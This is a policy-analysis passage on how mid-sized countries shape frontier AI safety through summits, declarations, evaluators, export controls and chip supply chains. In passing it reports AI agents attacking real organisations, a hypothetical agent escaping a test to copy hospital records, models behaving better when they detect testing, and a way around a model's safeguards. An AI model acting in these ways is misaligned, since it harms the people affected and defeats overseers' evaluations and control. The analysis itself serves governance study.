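Singapore can bring together people who rarely work on the same document, though it has no scientist as prominent as Bengio. In April 2025 its government hosted a conference of AI researchers that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. A second conference in May 2026 led to a new edition that July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

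The American contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The Chinese contributors include staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from a research academy under the Chinese industry ministry. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also took part. No one from an American government body is listed. Everyone contributed as an individual, which made it easier for rivals to join but means that their participation does not commit their employers to anything.

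The first edition divided safety research into assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The second adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse. It gives more attention to models that anyone can download, and to models that can detect testing and may behave better because of it. A companion document sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving them only the access they need and being able to interrupt them. These priorities are useful to an institute like AISI when it decides what to test next.

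The Singapore government wants the Consensus to attract more public and private money for safety research. One could fairly easily check whether it has, for example by looking for research councils that cite it in calls for proposals or companies that say they moved staff to one of the listed problems. Without such evidence, agreement on the list shows only that experts in both countries see similar problems. Some of them would have worked on those problems anyway, and a year of accidents may have done more than the first edition to prompt the new material on agents.

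The 2026 edition also gives reason to doubt that research funding buys safety. Casper and Mindermann report that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, but need stronger incentives to use them. A company can learn from better research how to contain an agent and still not spend the time to do it. Singapore's document therefore reaches step 1. Its main value may come later, if American and Chinese officials decide to negotiate and need technical language that experts from both countries have already accepted.

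### Why developers accepted evaluators in September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work within it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the Indian news agency ANI reported. Supporters of safety institutes could credit three years of careful testing for these commitments. Another obvious explanation is that the companies needed to reassure people because both companies' AI agents had recently attacked real organisations.

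The timing favours the rival explanation. Both companies had shared models with AISI for nearly two years without making a pledge of this kind, and then made one within about two months of disclosing serious incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, a committee of the UK Parliament was also asking ministers whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still enough. A company that expects stricter laws has reason to make a voluntary pledge first.

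The incidents don't fully explain why the companies chose outside evaluators, though, since they could have promised only better internal security. By 2026 they had worked with government testers and with nonprofits such as METR in the US and Apollo Research in Britain, so they knew roughly what outside testing would involve. Google DeepMind expanded its research partnership with AISI in December 2025, before the summer's incidents, so at least one developer saw some value in the institute without a crisis. The incidents probably determined when the companies made their pledges, but some of what they promised may have come from their earlier experience with testing.

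Mid-sized countries deserve only part of the credit for that earlier testing, because METR is American. The pledges might also do little for Britain's AISI if the companies choose American evaluators. Less than two weeks after Amodei's announcement, Politico reported that Anthropic had not given AISI Mythos 5.1. Anthropic evidently put a request from the White House ahead of its promise to admit outsiders.

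Public spending on expertise has clearly reached step 2, since other governments copied Britain's institute and use its tools. It has also contributed to company commitments at step 3, though accidents and EU law were probably stronger causes. At step 4, developers have repaired safeguards after British and American testers broke them, but no developer is publicly known yet to have held back or retrained a model because a mid-sized country's institute found a fault.

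AISI could settle much of this by publishing a log of the faults it reports, with the dates it told the developer and the dates the developer fixed them. The log could leave out technical details and appear months later, when attackers could no longer use the faults. The contracts behind the September pledges would be more informative than the announcements, because they would show whether the evaluators can publish without the company's permission and whether a bad result delays a release. It would also help to know whether companies that have had no public accident accept the same terms.

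## Do summits and joint declarations bind the countries that build AI?

Outside evaluators rely on company promises, many of them made at summits. Since 2023, governments have met to discuss AI at least once a year, usually in a mid-sized country, and most meetings have ended with a joint text. Nearly all of these texts are soft law, so no court can hold the US or China to them. Signing could still matter if the text gives companies a deadline, or if a government would be embarrassed to break its word.

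Natorski (2025) finds in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still make the decisions in these forums, even when companies and campaigners take part. Only a few states participate continuously in the most important forums. The effect of a declaration therefore depends largely on what a few governments do after signing it.

### From Hiroshima to Seoul

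Japan began one of the earliest efforts, the Hiroshima Process, when it chaired the G7 in 2023. That October, the G7 countries, including the US, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its eleven points include testing models, publishing their limits, and protecting them from theft.

In February 2025 the OECD gave companies a standard way to report how they follow the code. Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, and a year later the total was 25. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them, so the reports are useful mainly for comparing what companies claim. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to the reporting system in May 2026. A month later, the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their summit texts.

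Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The US, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed its declaration. They warned of "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and from unintended problems of control, Computer Weekly reported. They also promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, which led to the International AI Safety Report. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading developers to work together on testing models before release.

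South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including the US but not China, signed a statement there. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed that a model could pose "severe risks" if it meaningfully helped non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. Governments and companies planned to define thresholds for such risks at the following summit, in Paris.

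### The turn to investment and access

Governments did not set those thresholds at the Paris summit, which France and India hosted in February 2025. Its final statement was signed by 58 countries, including China but not the US or Britain, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The priorities in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* include wider access, innovation, jobs and sustainability. The statement lists safety among the qualities AI should have, alongside openness and inclusiveness.

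The US and Britain, which both rejected the Paris AI summit's statement, had different complaints. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Britain thought the statement did too little on national security and lacked practical detail on global governance. Nigerian broadcaster TVC News reports that Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

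*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the summit as a signal of commitment to accelerating AI and an adjustment to politics after the US election. But the agenda had begun to change before that election. In May 2024, six months earlier, the British government was already calling the French meeting the "AI Action Summit", without the word "safety". France also used the summit to attract investment, so American pressure can't fully explain the new agenda.

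India continued in this direction with the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Delhi declaration dealt mainly with access to AI, skills and economic growth, and 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the US, China and Britain. The head of the American delegation said that week that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI, so the American endorsement did not mean that Washington would accept international rules.

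Developers also made voluntary promises in Delhi to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Testing in more languages could help them find safeguards that fail outside English. According to Digital Watch, Nicolas Miailhe, the founder of AI Safety Connect, opened a side event on broader safety coordination by describing the billions and perhaps trillions of dollars now going into frontier AI.

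Natorski observes that international texts on AI routinely pair opportunities with risks. This makes it easy for a new summit host to change the emphasis. France and India, for example, could give more attention to growth without renouncing anything their ministers had signed in Seoul.

### What companies did with their Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best test of whether a summit can influence developers. Sixteen companies signed them in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories include most of the leading American developers, Mistral, Cohere, the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung, and a few Chinese companies such as Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

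Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable, and how it would keep its models below that threshold. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if their safeguards were inadequate.

The deadline seems to have prompted several of them to publish. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 all published their first frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, and xAI released a draft as the Paris summit opened. This timing is hard to explain without the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve were among the 20 companies that signed the commitments in Seoul or joined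 later, so 60% of the signatories had kept this promise, some of them late. IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among those missing from the list.

Companies find it much easier to publish a safety framework than to follow it when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might lower its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

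Anthropic's revision seems to conflict with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company can't control. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones overtake it, but that was equally true when Anthropic signed in May 2024. The revised policy is weaker on restraint, though it improves disclosure by adding regular risk reports and a published roadmap for safety work.

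Other companies strengthened their frameworks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover the risks that a model might manipulate people on a large scale or interfere with its operators' ability to shut it down. xAI replaced its draft with a finished framework in August 2025, about three months after its own deadline.

The commitments carry no penalties, but critics can cite them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing detailed safety information at the same time. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, the fact that Google felt it had to explain itself is evidence of a norm, even if Google broke it.

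Britain and South Korea deserve some credit for spreading safety frameworks to companies that had none. They did not invent the idea, since Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023. They also had the Biden administration's support for the Seoul summit.

### A treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a convention on AI that is more binding than a summit declaration. It opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, give people a way to challenge serious violations, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

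The convention's duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the same duties or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". A government that prefers voluntary schemes could argue that they meet this requirement.

The convention also excludes national defence, and governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Research on AI systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI agent that escapes a test and copies hospital records might therefore fall under the convention, but training a dangerous model in a secure laboratory probably would not.

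The US, Britain, Norway, Israel and the EU were among the ten that signed the convention on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025. China did not sign. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and a year after it opened for signature no signatory had ratified it. The US signed under the Biden administration and does not have to apply the convention unless it ratifies it.

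Even if the convention were in force, it would have no international regulator to fine developers or inspect models. It would work mainly through national laws and courts. That could help people whom a government's AI system had treated unfairly, but it would do much less to control frontier models.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN includes countries that the smaller forums leave out. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the US opposed, to approve the 40 members of a scientific panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Tanner and colleagues report that in its first findings, in July, the panel warned that AI agents' ability to do software tasks was doubling every four to seven months while reliable ways of controlling them lagged behind. The panel made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought these would politicise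 the evidence.

All 193 UN members could then discuss AI at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which El Salvador and Estonia chaired. The US sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. At a later Brookings discussion, several participants saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

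The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions in preparation for Geneva. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI, while most other groups put safety first. This is unusually clear evidence of what governments want, and it fits the pattern in national budgets. It suggests that even a UN forum without the US and China would not automatically prioritize frontier safety.

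The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year term. Unless the mandate is extended, the panel could keep producing evidence after governments no longer have a UN dialogue in which to discuss it.

### Norway and Finland's call for control

The attacks by AI agents in July put safety back at the centre of diplomacy. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper from March, had argued that a crisis could make rapid global progress politically possible. Company executives also contributed to this shift. Anews, a Turkish news site, reports that Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre described a new initiative as a response to AI companies' concerns about their increasingly capable systems.

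Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. According to the text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
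2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

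The 22 original signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The countries are Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The group is varied, though more than half of its members are European.

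Reports differ on whether France signed. The Finnish president's text includes no French signatory, and Hindustan Times (2026) lists France as absent along with the US, China and Britain. Infocom, a Greek technology news site, also notes that Italy and Poland were absent. France was therefore not an original signatory. The Commission's signature may have caused some confusion about which EU countries took part.

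Britain's absence is more surprising, given its record on AI safety. According to Chatham House, Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed Britain to leading work on a global agreement in his speech to the General Assembly. He may have wanted to keep control of a separate British initiative.

Stubb told Politico that he wanted to build enough momentum for the US and China to join, according to Infocom. He and Støre chose not to ask for AI development to slow or pause. They also left the form of the new institution open, though Stubb would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA is an awkward precedent for mid-sized countries, because an American president proposed it and the Soviet Union joined at the start.

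The word "mandatory" in the first request is also ambiguous. The leaders addressed the request to companies, but only governments can make a test legally mandatory. South Korea, which already has binding evaluation duties for developers, did not sign the Call. Canada, Australia and Singapore asked companies to do something their own laws did not require.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, called the initiative too hesitant. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the US to enforce existing laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is probably right that enforcement would be faster, but it would depend on the two authorities with the most power over developers and give Kenya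 or Singapore very little influence.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call, which other leaders can still endorse. In October around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for a more specific body that would set standards for containing dangerous AI systems and keep a register of serious incidents. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the EU's technology chief had told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. Her view suggests that the Commission may not push hard for a new institution, even though its president signed the Call.

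### The follow-up in Paris

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on the subject for about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The resulting text, known as the Paris Call or Paris Declaration, lists the Norwegian and Finnish initiative among the efforts it builds on.

The list of signatories changed after the first announcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, lists nine countries and nine companies. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK were not among the original signatories in September, so the Paris text is the clearest evidence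 that support has spread.

In November, nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc's list also includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and install mechanisms for shutting models down. The shutdown promise explicitly covers training and use inside the company. This is useful because the July attacks happened during tests, when European regulators may have less power. Governments and developers also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common format and create a public repository for them.

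Several promises have broad qualifications. Developers will support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough. On incident reporting, the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, emphasised afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. It also reports that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

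The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration had no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, made the same criticism in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He had no objection to the contents but said they would never work without regulators to follow up. Canada's federal government could act on that criticism, since it doesn't need American permission to create a regulator.

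US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the US did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Led by | US signed? | China signed? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (October 2023) | Japan, through the G7 | Yes | No | Voluntary conduct for developers |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | UK | Yes | Yes | Shared concern about severe risks |
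| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | South Korea and UK | Yes | No | Severe risks and thresholds |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | France and India | No | Yes | Access, innovation and sustainability |
| Delhi declaration (February 2026) | India | Yes | Yes | Access, skills and growth |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Norway and Finland | No | No | Mandatory testing and a possible new institution |
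| Paris Call (November 2026) | France | No | No | Evaluation, shutdown and warnings |

The US and China both signed only the Bletchley and Delhi declarations, which asked for little specific action. Neither signed the two texts from autumn 2026, which asked for more. This may mean that the two countries avoid more demanding texts, but the US also changed president during this period and China does not belong to the G7, which could help explain the pattern.

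### The deals made without them

Washington and Beijing made their own arrangement four days after Norway and Finland launched the Call. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned to talk again by November. China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported.

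The Call probably did not cause this. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva security institute GCSP, reports that Bessent had said in May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. It argues that the major powers increasingly recognise the same few extreme dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. If so, they may cooperate out of fear of those dangers, even if mid-sized countries do nothing.

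Trump also made a deal with American companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, so it is legally no stronger than the Paris Call. But four of its six signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, are not among the Paris signatories. Companies seem to value a promise to the White House more than one to Macron, probably because the American government can do much more to help or hurt them.

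The rival powers are also recruiting mid-sized countries for their own groups. At a June meeting of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, the US and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined the group at that meeting and supported the Call three months later. They may see no conflict between growth and testing, but the US government could reasonably doubt that they would risk their access to American technology for the Call.

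In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Speakers at the Brookings discussion noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and described the signing as more a display than a set of clear commitments.

### Plans for the G7 and G20

Carney's reported support for a US-led coalition at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026 suggests that some mid-sized countries might rather join an American initiative than try to bind the US from outside. At the same summit, Macron urged the G7 to cooperate on regulation and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an "international forum" to develop guardrails, according to the American radio station WGAU (2026).

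Most of the AI commitments that Tanner and colleagues describe from Évian concern children. They include adapting chatbots to a user's age and preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images. Leaders also discussed incident sharing and supply chains. An American-led coalition could be much more effective than the Call if the US applied its rules to American developers. But Canada would then be contributing to an American policy, with little recourse if Washington changed its mind.

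Britain will have another opportunity when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 is more representative than the G7, since it includes China, Brazil, India and South Africa as well as the US. Burnham has promised to put AI high on the agenda, and Støre has asked the British presidency to take up the issue. Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the UK government.

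The G20 normally works by consensus, so an American or Chinese objection could reduce a British code to general principles. The other members could instead proceed without the objector. SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder* describes how the US boycotted the 2025 Johannesburg summit and the other leaders adopted a declaration that included responsible AI governance. This preserved the wording but placed no obligation on the US. Krasodomski thinks Britain needs the support of both the US and China.

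### How far declarations have reached

Summits have clearly reached step 1, where others adopt the wording. The Seoul commitments and Paris Call reached step 3, where companies make promises. The frameworks published in February 2025 are good evidence of step 4, but only for what companies disclose. No developer is publicly known to have held back a model because of a joint declaration. There is no good evidence of step 5, since the White House accord and the US-China dialogue both have more likely causes.

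The Paris Call could provide a better test if its signatories set a deadline. Researchers could then compare signatories such as Microsoft and OpenAI with Google and Meta, which did not sign. If only the signatories publish evaluations in the common format, the declaration is a likely reason. If all four companies do, EU law, customers or the White House accord might explain it equally well. The shutdown promise would need a harder test, in which an independent evaluator checks whether a company can stop a model that is still in training.

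Governments could also show that they are committed to what they signed by writing the Call's first request into their own laws. For the US and China, the strongest evidence would be a negotiating record or official explanation showing that one of them accepted a specific duty because the other signatories asked for it.

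## Does dependence on foreign AI outweigh the leverage these countries hold?

A government that wants more than a signature on a declaration needs something to bargain with, and must consider what the other side could withhold in return. In June 2026, the US government withheld the most advanced AI models from every other country for almost three weeks.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. Anthropic had given Mythos 5, like the earlier Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which used it to find flaws in software. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 of them, in more than fifteen countries, worked in areas such as energy, water, health and telecoms. The countries included France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and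 South Korea.

On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting both models to any country or any foreign national, even one living in the US. He feared that military intelligence users in China or Russia might get hold of them, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon had told officials about a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the workaround exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, but it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

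The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department relied on a power in a 2018 export-control law that it had apparently never used before. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export law mainly covers goods, software and technical information that cross borders, but foreign customers use a frontier model over the internet while the model stays on American computers. Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court.

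Allies that asked for exceptions had little success. When Britain lobbied for one, a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). At the G7 summit in Évian a few days later, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that these partners could have been countries or companies. The summit ended without a deal. According to Clubic, Washington would have defined "trusted partner" status and could have withdrawn it at any time.

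Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" but thought it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also promised more money for French AI.

Lutnick let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with it on standards and releases for future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Complaints from allies may have helped get the controls lifted, but the reported terms contain nothing for allies.

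The episode also set a safety precedent, because a government made a developer withdraw a frontier model worldwide over a suspected fault in its safeguards. No mid-sized country is known to have done this. The allies mostly responded by asking for the model back. They had good reason, since some of their organisations were using it to protect hospitals and power systems, but their response shows that they are likely to ask for access when it conflicts with caution.

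### How a supplier can apply pressure

Dependence on American AI involves more than the models. The links differ mainly in how quickly a country would feel the loss.

| Link | What the US could do | Time before it hurts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | End access | Hours | Mythos and Fable, June 2026 |
| Cloud services | Close accounts or remove a model from the service | Hours to days | Fable on Amazon's cloud, June 2026 |
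| Chips | Refuse export licences | Months to years | Controls on sales to China since 2022 |
| Security ties | Withhold intelligence, weapons or troops | Days to years | Ukraine, March 2025 |

Cloud services make dependence hard to avoid, because a company in Milan may use a model from the American company Anthropic through Amazon without dealing with Anthropic directly. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the June cut-off affected customers of both Amazon and Anthropic. Ordinary services such as email carry a similar risk. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court.

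Chip controls work more slowly, because chips already delivered keep running. Security ties may be the strongest form of pressure, even when nobody mentions them in AI negotiations. The US stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025 while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. A government that relies on American troops would have to consider the risk of a similar cutoff before refusing an American request about AI.

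Applying pressure also hurts the supplier. Macron argued at the G7 that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment. Critics of the June order thought it gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. The harm would grow if the US applied pressure often, since customers would start paying for alternatives.

### When trade threats change the rules

Canada abandoned a 3% tax on large digital companies on 29 June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and a day before the first payments were due. The talks resumed, but the concession kept them going for only a few months. Trump broke them off again that October over an Ontario television advertisement.

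The EU held out in a similar dispute. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries that had digital taxes or regulations. On 5 September the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising, although it had delayed the decision for a few days over trade concerns. The EU also published its Code of Practice for AI in July 2025, three months after American diplomats urged it not to adopt the draft.

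Canada sends about three-quarters of its exported goods to the US, a far larger share than the EU does, which probably explains much of the difference. But Britain kept its own digital services tax in its May 2025 trade deal with Trump, so a country acting alone doesn't always have to give in. Still, ECFR notes that the US has used its technological lead to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

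None of these cases was about a safety test. A test would usually cost an American company less than a tax, and the US now asks for some tests itself, so Washington might object less to one, though it might object more if a foreign test could delay a model the US considers important to its security.

### What mid-sized countries control

Companies in these countries also make things that American AI companies need. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Those chips need fast memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The American company Micron is the only other large supplier. Japanese companies dominate the supply of several chemicals used in chipmaking, and ASML in the Netherlands has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines.

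Other resources are easier to replace. Canada and Norway have plentiful hydropower, but developers can build data centres elsewhere. The Emirati fund MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, though both companies have other investors. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so it can vote for safety proposals at shareholder meetings but can't pass them on its own. Talented researchers matter a lot, but a government usually can't order them to stop working for Google.

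Taiwan's position looks the strongest, but Taiwan needs American protection against China. TSMC has also promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, which will gradually make its factories in Taiwan less essential. South Korea, which hosts about 28,500 American troops, also relies on American protection, though less heavily.

Many countries that hold these resources also work with the US through Pax Silica. On 15 November 2026 Japan, South Korea, Britain, India and five other countries signed the group's declaration on securing the technology behind AI, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The Netherlands and Germany were expected to follow. Membership may give these countries a say in American plans, but it would also make it more awkward for them to withhold supplies from the US.

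### Working through one chokepoint: ASML

ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch government can refuse to license their export, but it doesn't control the supply of all their parts. Zeiss makes the mirrors in Germany, and an ASML subsidiary makes the light sources in San Diego. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries to American chipmakers, the US could block exports of the light sources.

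Nobody could replace ASML's EUV machines quickly. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began large-scale production with the technology only in about 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The US would have more help from existing suppliers but would probably still need several years.

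A ban on new machines would also take a long time to hurt AI developers, because factories could keep making chips with the machines they have. Refusing spare parts and maintenance would hurt them sooner. Either measure would first hurt TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, whose governments would be natural partners in any coalition of mid-sized countries.

Using ASML as leverage would do serious harm to the Dutch economy. The company had sales of about €33 billion in 2025 and is one of the country's most important employers. In 2024 the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around ASML's headquarters, partly to discourage the company from expanding abroad. Since the government already has to persuade ASML to stay, using it as leverage would risk its departure.

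This chokepoint works, but so far the Netherlands has used it for an American goal. It has blocked ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, after American lobbying, and began restricting some older machines in 2023, again in line with American policy. Washington also claims authority over foreign chipmaking equipment that contains American technology, though it exempted Dutch and Japanese exports from one such rule in December 2024 because both countries had their own controls.

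China has shown that withholding supplies can change US policy. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, chips and weapons. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the US suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. But China could absorb American retaliation far better than the Netherlands could.

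Japan's experience is a better guide for a mid-sized country. In July 2019, during a dispute about wartime labour, Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three materials used in chips and displays. South Korea did not back down. Its companies found other suppliers or began making more of one material, hydrogen fluoride, at home. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, after relations had improved for other reasons. By then, Japanese suppliers had lost sales they could not easily recover.

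These cases suggest that a chokepoint is most useful for deterring the US from cutting a country off, and less useful for demanding major concessions. A small request, such as sharing test results on models that could attack Dutch hospitals, has a much better chance because agreeing to it would be less of a burden on the US than a dispute.

### Carnegie's four futures

A country's leverage also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) considers how fast the frontier advances and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best models and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Losing access to the best American model is an inconvenience if the premium is small, but if it is large, a country could fall behind in productivity and be unable to defend its networks.

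The two variables produce four scenarios, whose names fit the combinations below. For Chokepoint World, Carnegie advises countries to find a place in the supply chain, or some other connection, that makes the US reluctant to cut them off. The other strategies and the last column are inference.

| Progress and gap | Scenario | Sensible strategy | What it could mean for safety norms |
|---|---|---|---|
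| Fast, large | Chokepoint World | Hold something the US needs | Few developers to restrain, but Washington decides who may test them |
| Fast, small | Transform or Die | Adopt AI and strengthen defences quickly | Dangerous abilities spread before governments can agree on rules |
| Slow, large | Tiered Access | Negotiate for good access | Time to include testing and incident reports in access deals |
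| Slow, small | Adopt for Advantage | Use cheap models widely | Buyers can switch suppliers, so market rules have the most force |

Chokepoint World is the hardest case for an institute like Britain's AISI. Winter-Levy and his colleagues expect that national security agencies would push to limit who could use the most powerful models. Some allied government agencies might still get access, but the US could decide what they could publish. A norm would have to bind only a few American companies, so the US could establish one quickly if it wanted to. Mid-sized countries would have influence mainly through whatever the US still needed from them.

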